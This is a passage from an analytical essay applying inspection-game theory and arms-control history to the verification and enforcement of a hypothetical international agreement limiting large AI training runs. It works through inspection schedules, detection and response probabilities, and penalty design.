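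Both fields lack good figures for what each target is worth. *GUARD* reports that limited access to these values has hindered practical evaluation of the algorithms. Researchers often substitute random payoffs. The paper finds that this makes defense look too easy, because the defender can get close to the best possible result with very few resources or with a plan that has almost no randomness. The payoffs in an AI example are invented too. The rule for dividing effort holds for any payoffs, but the estimate of how much effort is enough could be far off.

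The assumption that the attacker sees the plan may suit treaties better than airports. A terrorist has to watch patrols for weeks to learn their pattern, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* notes legitimate concerns about whether the model always fits. The parties to an AI agreement would negotiate the inspection rules and so would know the odds of inspection from the start. Knowing the odds need not weaken deterrence. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that an inspector who commits to a randomized schedule can induce the other side to comply while inspections remain, even though the schedule is the same one the inspector would have used without the commitment.

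## Scheduling inspections and announcing the plan

In von Stengel's result, compliance ends when the inspectors have used their last visit, and a developer that can count the visits knows when that happens. If an agreement allows three visits a year and the third takes place in May, the developer can safely run a forbidden job for the rest of the year. The inspectorate therefore has to decide how long to hold its visits back, as well as how many to pay for.

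In Dresher's game, the inspectorate can catch a violation only in the period when it happens. In the playing-for-time game, the inspectorate always finds the violation eventually and tries to shorten the delay.

### Three inspections in twelve months

In Dresher's zero-sum game, the inspectorate has m inspections to spread over n periods, say months. Each month it decides whether to use one, and at the same moment the inspected party decides whether to violate. The party intends at most one violation and knows how many inspections are left. If it violates in a month without an inspection, it gains 1. If it violates in a month with an inspection, the inspectors always catch it, and it loses b and the game ends.

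Let v(n, m) be the inspectorate's average payoff when n months and m inspections remain and both sides play as well as they can. Two cases are obvious. With no inspections left, the party violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. With at least as many inspections as months, inspectors can come every month, so the party complies and v(n, m) = 0. In every other case, the first month looks like this, with the inspectorate's payoff in each cell:

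| | Party complies this month | Party violates this month |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | v(n−1, m−1) | b |
| **No inspection** | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

The inspectorate inspects with the probability p that makes the two columns equal on average:

p × v(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) × v(n−1, m) = p × b − (1 − p).

This is a recursion, because it gives the value of a long game in terms of shorter ones. If b = 1 and two months and one inspection are left, the left side is −p and the right side is 2p − 1, so p = 1/3 and the value is −1/3. Substituting that value into the equation for three months and one inspection gives p = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. Repeating this step gives the value for any number of months.

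Von Stengel found formulas that skip the intermediate steps. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i months out of n, and for b = 1 let

S(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m).

Then

p = S(n−1, m−1)/S(n, m) and v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m)/S(n, m).

With 12 months and three inspections, S(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299, S(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, and C(11, 3) = 165. The inspectorate should inspect in the first month with probability 67/299, or 22 percent, and the value of the game is −165/299, or −0.55. As a check, a party that violates in the first month succeeds with probability 232/299 and fails with probability 67/299, so it gains 165/299 on average.

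Three inspections in 12 months average out to a 25 percent chance of inspection each month, but the plan starts with a lower probability because an inspection used in January can't deter a violation in June. After that, each month's probability depends on what has happened so far.

| Months left | Inspections left | Probability of inspecting this month | Party's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 22% | 0.55 |
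| 11 | 3 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 11 | 2 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 38% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Counting visits helps the party somewhat. If it had to choose its month in advance and the inspectorate drew three months at random, the party's average gain would be 0.50 instead of 0.55.

A harsher penalty reduces the party's gain but never removes it as long as there are fewer inspections than months, because the inspectorate may use its last inspection early and a patient party can wait for that. With b = 9, the party gains only 0.07 on average, and the inspectorate inspects in the first month with probability 9 percent, since an inspection held in reserve now deters more.

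Von Stengel extends the game to several violations with different rewards. His example is a state that steals nuclear material in installments, where the last theft may be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The inspectorate's best plan does not depend on how many violations the inspected party intends or what each is worth. The plan also stays the same if the inspectorate never learns what happened in the months it did not inspect, which is the realistic case.

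This result holds only if the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of what that violation would have gained. Von Stengel shows that under any other rule, the best plan depends on how many violations are still to come. Training runs probably don't meet this condition. If a forbidden run takes two months, the first month's work is worth little without the second, so a penalty proportional to the gain would be close to zero for a developer caught in the first month. A real agreement is unlikely to set such a low penalty just because inspectors came early.

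### One surprise visit before a final inspection

The playing-for-time game comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors take a full inventory at the start and end of the year. In the simplest version, they can also make one visit in between, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The operator plans to start a violation at the beginning of the year or just after one of those dates. Each side chooses in advance without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the number of quarters from the start of the violation until the inspectors find it.

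| Violation starts | Visit after quarter 1 | Visit after quarter 2 | Visit after quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start of the year** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **After quarter 1** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **After quarter 2** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **After quarter 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row has a 3 because the visit comes just before the violation begins, so the operator is not inspected again until the final inventory.

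Common sense suggests a visit in the middle of the year. An operator that expects this starts either at once or just after the visit and gets two quarters. The inspectorate can do slightly better with a lottery. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of the three dates. The operator should have no favorite among the first three starting times, so

q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ = 3q₁ + q₂ + 2q₃ = 2q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃.

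Subtracting one side from another gives q₁ = 2q₃ and q₂ = 3q₃, so the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. These are the only probabilities left in the cone of deterrence at its narrowest. The average time to detection is 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. Giving each date the same probability would be no better than the fixed midyear visit, because an operator that starts at once would still have two quarters on average before detection. A second visit in the year shortens the average to four months, and a third shortens it to three.

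A single visit shortens the average time to detection more when inspectors have more dates to choose from. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solves the game for any number of dates. If inspectors can visit at the end of any month from January to November, his formula gives an average of 4.7 months. The probability of a visit rises from 1/11 at the end of January to 1/5 at the end of July, drops to 6 percent at the end of August, and is zero after that. As the number of dates grows, the average approaches 1/e of the year, about 4.4 months. The inspectorate never visits in roughly the last 37 percent of the year, because the final inventory will soon reveal anything that starts then.

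With a gain of d for each quarter before detection and a loss of b after it, a violation brings the operator 11/6 × d − b on average, so it complies if

b/d > 11/6.

Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game when a visit may miss a violation but the final inventory always finds it. The inspector's best strategy then shifts probability toward visits early in the year.

| Chance that the visit misses | After quarter 1 | After quarter 2 | After quarter 3 | Average time to detection |
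|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 50% | 17% | 5.5 months |
| 10% | 37% | 56% | 7% | 5.8 months |
| 40% | 56% | 44% | 0% | 7.4 months |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.2 months |

An operator with little fear of the visit starts violating early and hopes to go undetected until the end of the year. If an early visit does detect the violation, it shortens the delay before detection more than a later visit would. Misses also raise the penalty needed for compliance. With a 40 percent chance of a miss, b/d must exceed 2.47 instead of 1.83.

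An inspectorate can make up for less thorough visits by making more of them, though this can take more work in total. For a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate three ways to hold the average time to detection at six months. Inspectors can check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. The single visit takes the least total work and travel, but that might change if inspectors could not finish 84 seals in a day and had to stay overnight.

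### Why the odds need not depend on payoffs

The odds of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 do not depend on d or b. The operator's payoff from a violation is d times the delay minus b, which rises with the delay for any d and b. The lottery that minimizes the operator's longest average delay therefore also minimizes its largest average payoff.

The choice of dates doesn't depend on the payoffs, which helps when the payoffs are guesses. Suppose one analyst thinks b/d is 2.5 for a state and another thinks it is 1.5. One visit a year is enough if b/d is above 11/6, and two are enough if it is above 4/3, so the analysts disagree about whether one visit is enough but have no reason to disagree about the dates. The inspectorate can settle the schedule first and, if it can afford to, add a second visit to be safe under either estimate. It can also choose dates with the same odds for every state with similar facilities,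 so the schedule doesn't reveal which states it trusts. The odds do depend on how often a visit misses a violation, but inspectors can test that in exercises.

The odds are more sensitive to what the operator can see. Suppose the operator can wait for the visit and start a violation afterwards. Under the lottery, the visit comes after 11/6 quarters on average, which leaves 13/6 quarters until the final inventory. If b/d is 2.1, the lottery deters an operator that has to plan in advance but not one that can wait. A fixed visit in the middle of the year works better against an operator that waits, because it leaves two quarters on either side. An operator will almost certainly notice an inspection, so a secret schedule helps less than the first calculation suggests unless a violation takes long to prepare.

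Avenhaus and Krieger use an example to show how sensitive the solutions are to small changes in the assumptions. If a visit also catches a violation that starts on the same day, the best odds become 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the average delay falls to four months. False alarms also matter, since in several of their games with two or more visits, the inspectorate can ignore the payoffs only if false alarms never occur.

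Dresher's game has the property only in part, because the plan doesn't depend on the number or value of the violations but does depend on the penalty factor b. An inspectorate that cannot estimate b would not know whether to inspect in the first month with a probability of 22 percent or 9 percent.

### Announcing the plan and keeping to it

In the two-by-two game, the inspected party violates a ninth of the time if the inspectorate makes no commitment. If the inspectorate commits to inspecting slightly more than a third of the time, the inspected party complies. The inspectorate's average payoff then rises from −0.11 to −0.03, because its only remaining losses come from inspections that find no violation. Giving up the freedom to react in this way is called inspector leadership.

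Leadership has a larger effect in Dresher's game, but it does not bring full compliance. The table applies von Stengel's formulas to three inspections in 12 months. It assumes that b = 1 and that the inspectorate loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.2 from a detected one, as in the two-by-two game.

| | Plan not announced | Same plan, announced and binding |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a violation | 96% | 55% |
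| Years with a violation that escapes detection | 76% | 55% |
| Inspectorate's average payoff | −0.80 | −0.55 |
| Party's average payoff | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under the announced plan, the party waits until no inspections remain and then violates immediately, so inspectors never catch anyone. The plan still prevents more than 40% of the violations, but a finance ministry that judged the inspectorate by how many violators it caught might conclude that the plan was useless.

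The remaining violations all happen in years when the inspectors use their last visit before December. The agreement could prevent them by fixing the probability of a visit each month instead of the number of visits per year, which von Stengel mentions as a possible extension. With b = 1, if inspectors visit independently each month with a probability just above 1/2, a violation is unprofitable in every month, including December. This averages about six visits a year. If the agreement instead fixed the number at six, the party would still violate in 18 percent of years.

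The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many visits there will be in a year. In about one year in seven, there would be either three or fewer, or nine or more. The inspectorate needs reserve staff for the busy years, and it will have to convince a government that has just received its ninth visit that the number was due to chance.

In the playing-for-time game, announcing the plan usually changes nothing. The inspectorate has a fixed number of visits and saves nothing by skipping one, so it doesn't need a commitment to keep it from skipping visits. Avenhaus and Krieger report that announcing the plan matters mainly when false alarms are possible. An inspectorate that was certain of compliance would want to dismiss every alarm as false, and the operator could then cheat. If the inspectorate commits to acting on alarms above a published threshold, the operator may comply where it otherwise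 would not.

### Making the promise credible

An announced plan deters only if the inspected party expects the inspectorate to keep carrying it out even after years without a violation, when the visits look like a waste of money. One remedy is to set the budget at the same time as the plan. At the IAEA, according to Avenhaus and Krieger, the international community agrees on how often inspectors make interim visits and provides the money accordingly. An agency funded this way has little to gain from skipping visits.

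Both sides also need to be able to check the draw. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the inspected party can verify. Counting visits is a poor substitute for this check. An honest inspectorate that visits with probability 1/2 each month makes four or fewer visits in about one year in five, so a low count doesn't prove that it neglected its duty. Similarly, a run of visits to one state doesn't prove that the inspectorate singled it out.

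An ordinary public lottery would let everyone check the odds, but the developer would also learn whether inspectors were coming. Hashes, the short digital fingerprints that Cankaya uses for network traffic, can keep the result secret until the month is over and still let the developer check it. Before the year begins, the inspectorate picks a secret number from 0 to 99 for each month, attaches a long random string to it, and publishes the hash. At the start of the month, the developer sends its own number. The inspectorate adds the two numbers, keeps the last two digits, and visits if the result is below 51. When the month is over, the inspectorate reveals its number and the string, and the developer checks them against the hash and repeats the sum.

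Neither side can steer the result, because the inspectorate fixed its number before seeing the developer's, and the developer chose its own without knowing the inspectorate's. Without the random string, the developer could work out the inspectorate's number by hashing all 100 possible numbers and seeing which one matched. A second draw of the same kind can set the day of the visit.

This procedure proves that the inspectorate followed the draw, but not that its inspectors searched thoroughly. It also doesn't help if the host state delays their visas until the month is over. The agreement would have to treat such a delay as an inspection missed by the host and specify the consequences.

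### Training runs that finish before the year-end check

The playing-for-time game assumes that a final inventory always detects the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger call this an idealization even for nuclear material, but it is reasonable there because stolen plutonium is still missing at the end of the year. A forbidden training run that ended in March, however, leaves every chip in its rack, so a year-end inventory will not detect it without records of past work.

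Even a perfect search of old records would come too late to stop the developer from benefiting. The game assumes that detection ends the gain, but a developer that has copied its finished model to another site keeps it. Suppose that an audit at the end of the year is certain to find the run and leads to a penalty of 2. A developer whose model is worth 1 complies, but one whose model is worth 4 still comes out ahead by 2, so no schedule of audits can deter it. Deterring the first developer now requires a detection probability above 1/2, whereas anything above 1/3 was enough when detection came in time to remove the gain.

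The gain from a training run also arrives all at once, since a run that is 90 percent complete may be worth little. The argument for odds that don't depend on payoffs relied on every extra quarter before detection being worth the same, which is false for a training run.

Copying the safeguards schedule could therefore do harm. In the illustrative regime, 500 chips finish the forbidden run in 58 days. If inspectors can come only at the end of a quarter and can recognize a run only while it is in progress, the developer can start the day after one possible date and finish about a month before the next. Its chance of detection is then zero, whatever probabilities the inspectorate assigns to those dates. The monthly schedule has a similar gap because it includes no visits after the end of August, so a developer that starts on September 1 can finish before the end of October.

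Dresher's game suits AI better, since a violation that gets through its own period has succeeded. But calendar periods still give the developer something to plan around. An inspectorate can avoid this by making visits at random moments at a constant average rate, so that a visit yesterday says nothing about when the next will come. If it makes λ visits a year on average and a run lasts a fraction L of a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within the run is

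1 − e^(−λL).

The table shows the average number of visits a year needed to deter two developers that would each lose 2 if caught, assuming every visit during a run reveals the run in time to stop it. All figures are illustrative.

| Chips used | Length of the run | Developer that gains 1 (needs 33% detection) | Developer that gains 6 (needs 75% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58 days | 2.6 visits | 8.7 visits |
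| 1,000 | 29 days | 5.1 visits | 17 visits |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 51 visits | 175 visits |

An ordinary inspectorate could carry out the number of inspections needed for the slowest run. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, because a larger cluster finishes the run sooner and leaves inspectors less time. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of recognizing a run during an inspection, and failures are independent across inspections, the number needed doubles.

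Inspectors cannot fly to a data center 175 times a year, but they could demand data remotely that often. They could use the same kind of verifiable draw to pick random moments, request the records soon after each one, and visit only to check that the recording devices are intact. This would work only at sites that have such devices. A hidden data center has none, and inspectors cannot schedule visits to a site they have not found.

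## How much detection deters when the penalty is uncertain

The thresholds so far assume that a developer caught cheating always loses its gain and is penalized. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke its Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the United States. Such a violation had seemed very unlikely when the two countries signed the treaty, because detection was almost certain. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet leaders built the radar anyway because they expected the American response to be bearable.

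### Detection and response together

Let p be the chance that the inspectorate detects the violation on the route the developer chooses, and s the response probability, the chance that a detected violation meets a response that removes its gain and imposes the penalty. The developer gains G if it escapes and loses L if it doesn't (d and b in the earlier formulas). Detection and response both happen with probability ps, so cheating brings the developer

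(1 − ps)G − psL = G − ps(G + L)

on average. Compliance brings it zero, so it has no reason to cheat if

ps ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 2, the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a government response must be at least 1/3 to deter cheating. Detection on Route C is 66 percent, so governments must respond to about half of the violations that the inspectorate detects. If they respond to only 30 percent, even certain detection is not enough, because the developer's expected gain from cheating is still 1 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.1. The table gives the response probability needed to deter each of three developers that would lose 2 if penalized. All the figures are illustrative.

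| Detection probability | Developer that gains 1 | Developer that gains 4 | Developer that gains 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 81% | 41% | 82% | 93% |
| 95% | 35% | 70% | 79% |
| 100% | 33% | 67% | 75% |

Because the two probabilities multiply, improving the lower one helps more. If detection is 80 percent and response is 30 percent, raising detection by 10 percentage points adds 3 points to the product, while raising response by 10 adds 8. But an inspectorate can improve detection with its own budget, whereas the response depends on governments.

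Verification can also reduce the developer's gain, G. Strait's *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes both this effect and the effect on detection in its framework. A developer that has to split its chips among several buildings to avoid notice may finish later or with a worse model. If that lowers its gain from 4 to 3, the product needed to deter it falls from 67 to 60 percent.

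The inspectorate will rarely know G. If a developer's gain is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, a product of 1/3 deters it one time in three, and a product of 1/2 deters it two times in three. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, mentions the rough remedy of maximizing "excess deterrence", which in effect means aiming for the largest margin above the threshold the inspectorate expects.

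### Iklé's question

In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé argued that even a very high detection probability will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article at length and tests it against the following four decades.

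In his earlier RAND study, Iklé considered four consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He also thought the injured government might hesitate to endanger other policies that mattered more to it than a violation it could no longer prevent.

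Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. It takes away the violator's gain but adds no loss, so L is zero and G/(G + L) equals 1. Any chance of escaping detection or response then makes cheating worthwhile. A penalty worth a tenth of the gain lowers the threshold only to 91 percent. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that those who want to deter violations must be visibly ready to go beyond restoration, which means paying more for defense and risking a sharper arms race.

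Roberts finds that governments were better equipped to respond to violations by 2001. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle disputes, and sanctions could target individual companies. The worst violators were also isolated states such as Iraq and North Korea, which the great powers could punish without risking a nuclear war. But he finds few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime.

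Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, neither country would have the advantage of facing a weak violator, so Iklé's pessimism may fit better than Roberts's qualified optimism. Restoring the balance would also be awkward. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could train one too, but then there would be two models that the agreement was meant to prevent. Roberts describes a similar problem with biological weapons. The United States gave up its arsenal in 1969 and would not rebuild it in response to Russia's cheating.

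### Evidence, action and time

A response requires evidence that persuades other governments, a decision to act, and action before the response window closes. Suppose the evidence is persuasive 80 percent of the time, governments act on persuasive evidence 70 percent of the time, and they act in time in 90 percent of those cases. The response probability is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50,

which is just enough on Route C for the developer that gains 1. None of the three figures looks alarming alone, but if any of them were ten percentage points lower, the developer would cheat.

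Governments do not always believe an accuser. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and that its failure to make the case convinced many friendly governments that American evidence was unreliable. He adds that governments can find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment, so better evidence might not have persuaded all of them.

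Some detections persuade more people than others, and an inspectorate can allow for this in its calculations. Suppose other governments would accept 90 percent of detections by satellite, 80 percent of those from chip tracking and 40 percent of those from national intelligence. The chance that at least one layer on Route C produces evidence they accept is then

1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.32)(1 − 0.08) = 54 percent,

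compared with 66 percent for detection alone. This replaces the separate 80 percent chance that the evidence persuades, so the inspectorate should not also multiply by that.

Better instruments may not make the evidence clearer. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill points out that an alarm from a reliable system is more credible, but the other side is also less likely to have cheated because it would expect to be caught. Suppose a weak system detects 40 percent of violations and has a false alarm probability of 10 percent, and the inspected party cheats in 20 percent of periods. Half of the alarms are then true. A better system detects 80 percent of violations, has a false alarm probability of 5 percent, and deters so well that the party cheats in only 2 percent of periods. About a quarter of its alarms are true. Politicians who demand unambiguous evidence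 before they act could therefore ignore the better system.

Even a government that accepts the evidence may not punish a violation, because doing so would also harm its own interests. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) examines what keeps an agreement going when no third party enforces it. The injured party must then prefer punishing a violation to tolerating it. Suppose a trade embargo would reduce its payoff by 0.3 and tolerating one violation would reduce it by 0.2. It will tolerate the violation unless it expects the embargo to prevent enough future ones.

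Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may matter most. They study four violations between 1919 and 2009, and in three of them the violator generally cared more about cheating than the others did about stopping it. By 1927, for example, Britain and France were tired of enforcing German disarmament. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar, the only purely bilateral case and the only one that ended peacefully with compliance. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and a change of government in Moscow helped. America's allies doubted the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues think these allies would not have kept up the demand. Roberts found similar indifference in the 1990s, when Middle Eastern governments paid little attention to North Korea's violations and East Asian governments paid little attention to Iraq's.

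Each case also affects what the next cheater expects. Suppose a developer thinks the response probability is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, which averages to 50 percent. If it sees one detected violation punished, it should raise its estimate to 68 percent. If it instead sees one go unpunished, it should lower its estimate to 32 percent, which is too low for deterrence on Route C, and after two it should expect 24 percent. Roberts worried about the effect of unpunished violations with Iraq and North Korea, because governments could explain away one failure as unusual but would find it harder to explain two.

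In the four cases of Koch and colleagues, violations and disputes lasted between 10 and 17 years, while the forbidden run on 500 chips takes 58 days. If every response came too late to take away the model, the developer that gains 1 would have an average payoff of 1 − 0.66 × 0.56 × 2 = +0.26, where 0.56 is the chance that the evidence persuades and governments act. An inspectorate cannot make a diplomatic dispute shorter than a training run, so the parties would have to decide on the response before anyone cheats.

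### How severe the penalty turns out to be

The developer also has to guess how severe the response will be. Suppose governments are equally likely to take away the model and do nothing more, or to impose a penalty of 4. A developer that cares only about averages treats this as a guaranteed penalty of 2, so its threshold stays at 1/3. An inspectorate facing such a developer needs to know only the average severity.

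A risk-averse developer gives extra weight to the worst outcome. If it considers a loss of 4 three times as bad as a loss of 2, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 3, and its threshold falls to 25 percent. A developer that likes gambling may consider the loss of 4 only one and a half times as bad. The gamble is then as bad as a certain loss of 1.5, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. Vague threats therefore work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, much as Iklé expected of economic and political sanctions.

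Some leaders believe that they will lose power without the forbidden capability. According to Koch and colleagues, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il both thought their regimes were at stake, and sought compromises only when threatened with military force. For such a leader, G includes staying in office. If staying in office adds 9 to the original gain of 1, the threshold is 10/12, or 83 percent. A leader who expects to fall anyway may also have little left to lose, and if a penalty of 2 feels like only 0.5, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

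No inspectorate is likely to reach a detection probability that high, so reducing the leader's fear may work better. A security guarantee that cut the value of cheating from 10 to 3 would lower the threshold from 83 to 60 percent with the original penalty. A government that saw AI mainly as protection against a rival's AI might accept a similar assurance if it could confirm that the rival had stopped too.

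### Certainty or severity

Detection costs money, while a threat costs little until someone has to carry it out, so governments have reason to prefer rare inspections with harsh penalties. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) looks for the probability of conviction and the punishment that minimize the total cost of crime, police and punishment. If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves the number of crimes unchanged and saves money on police. The cheapest policy is then to make conviction extremely rare and punishment extremely harsh.

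In the inspection model, a penalty of 99 would deter the developer that gains 1 even if the product of detection and response were only 1 percent. But heavy penalties can reduce the chance that anyone imposes them. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Suppose governments would impose a penalty of 2 half the time but a penalty of 10 only a tenth of the time. The heavier penalty lowers the product needed to deter the developer from 33 to 9 percent, but on Route C the actual product falls from 33 to 7 percent, so a developer that the lighter penalty barely deterred would now cheat.

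Becker reports estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, who used data from US states on seven serious crimes. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk. A simpler possible explanation is that conviction also takes away the gain. For a cheater who is indifferent between cheating and complying, with gain G = 1 and penalty L = 2, raising the probability of punishment by a tenth lowers the average payoff from cheating to −0.10, while raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it only to −0.07. The probability of punishment then has the larger effect even on a risk-neutral cheater.

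Becker treats the probability of conviction as something the authorities choose. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objects that police react to offenders, such as speeding drivers, while the weather does not react to whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis calls ignoring this difference the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". If neither side commits to a strategy in advance, as in the two-by-two game, a larger fine changes how often the police patrol but not how often people speed.

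Wittman finds a related paradox, that better verification technology gets less use. In the two-by-two game, raising an inspection's detection probability from 60 to 90 percent lowers the required inspection rate from 56 to 37 percent. A parliament that saw inspectors carrying out fewer inspections might cut their budget just when their instruments had improved.

*Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo 2007) rebuilds Tsebelis's game with more detailed payoffs drawn from empirical studies and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. A treaty inspectorate that announces its plan and is bound by it does not inspect less when the penalty rises, so Becker's fixed probability of detection describes it better than Tsebelis's model of police who react. But the governments that decide how to respond to violations are seldom bound in the same way, so Tsebelis's warning still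 applies to them.

The crime estimates are weak evidence about states. Smigel and Ehrlich could compare thousands of offenses, while the known violations of major treaties are few. Long prison sentences also prevent crime by keeping offenders locked up, as Becker points out, so some of the apparent effect of severity is not deterrence. A state can leave a treaty or threaten its accusers, and its leaders can often shift the harm from sanctions onto the population. It is still plausible that certainty matters more than severity for states, mainly because of the arithmetic and the record of threats that nobody carried out.

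### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors have been more reliable at detecting violations than governments have been at responding to them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans. These systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were only a few, and the count excludes any that were never discovered. Older and weaker systems missed major violations, as in Iraq.

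In 1992, soon after North Korea accepted IAEA inspections, the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decisions. Koch and colleagues instead stress military threats, and observe that the United States moved from threats to inducements once the agreement was in place.

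The freeze lasted until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions on its nuclear program only after the test, 14 years after the first evidence of a violation. After the sixth test, in 2017, a new resolution strengthened earlier provisions for intercepting suspicious ships, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The response halted plutonium production for eight years, which has some value, but it did not remove what North Korea had gained from the violation.

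Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and the Council lifted its sanctions subject to a procedure known as snapback, which could restore them. If any state still in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so no member could use its veto to protect Iran from the penalty, as a permanent member could in an ordinary vote on sanctions.

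The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran started to exceed them in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025, less than two months before the right to use it expired. The UN sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them.

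Snapback worked as a legal device, because no government could block it. But it began only when a government chose to complain, which took six years, and it couldn't make Russia and China enforce the result. The American withdrawal in 2018 did a different kind of damage, because a state that suffers sanctions while it complies has less reason to keep complying, however good the inspections are.

### What AI law can punish today

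No international agreement penalizes a state for training too large an AI model, and the laws that exist apply mainly to companies. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the European market. The act places extra duties on developers of very large models but does not forbid training them. California's law on frontier AI allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, such as a large developer's failure to publish or follow its safety framework. Under American export law, a person who willfully sells controlled chips without a license can face up to 20 years in prison, which is relevant to the chip purchases needed for Route C.

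These penalties would be small beside the gain from a valuable forbidden model. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion expects such a model to earn it $5 billion. A $1 million penalty would be negligible, and a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so a company that kept the model would come out ahead even if punishment were certain. If the authorities also removed the whole gain, the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a response would still have to reach 77 percent to deter the company.

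Domestic law can restrain a company that cheats against its government's wishes. But if the government ordered the training run, it will not fine the developer, so other governments have to respond with trade measures, sanctions or force.

### Automatic penalties and the decision to join

The parties could raise the response probability by agreeing on penalties in advance and letting them take effect without a new decision. Daley proposes defining a significant breach and its consequences beforehand, with graduated steps such as more intensive inspection or suspended market access. Koch and colleagues also want governments to plan their responses before anyone cheats. They admit that a government may not want others to know about its preparations for a partner's violation, but argue that knowing about them would itself deter cheating.

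The objection is that a penalty can fall on an innocent party, and a state that fears this may stay outside. Let w be what an honest member gains from the agreement compared with staying out, after its costs. Let q be the chance that it suffers the penalty by mistake, in which case it loses L and also the benefits of membership. Joining is worth it on average only if

w − q(L + w) ≥ 0, or L ≤ w(1 − q)/q.

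This sets an upper limit on the penalty. Deterrence sets a lower one, because cheating must bring less than honest membership:

w + G − ps(G + w + L) ≤ w − q(L + w).

The table gives the penalties that satisfy both conditions when detection is 66 percent and w is 0.3. All the figures are illustrative.

| Response probability | Chance of a mistaken penalty | Penalties that work if cheating gains 1 | Penalties that work if cheating gains 4 |
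|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.8 to 29.7 | 8.1 to 29.7 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.1 to 5.7 | none |
| 90% | 5% | 0.4 to 5.7 | 2.7 to 5.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 to 2.7 | none |

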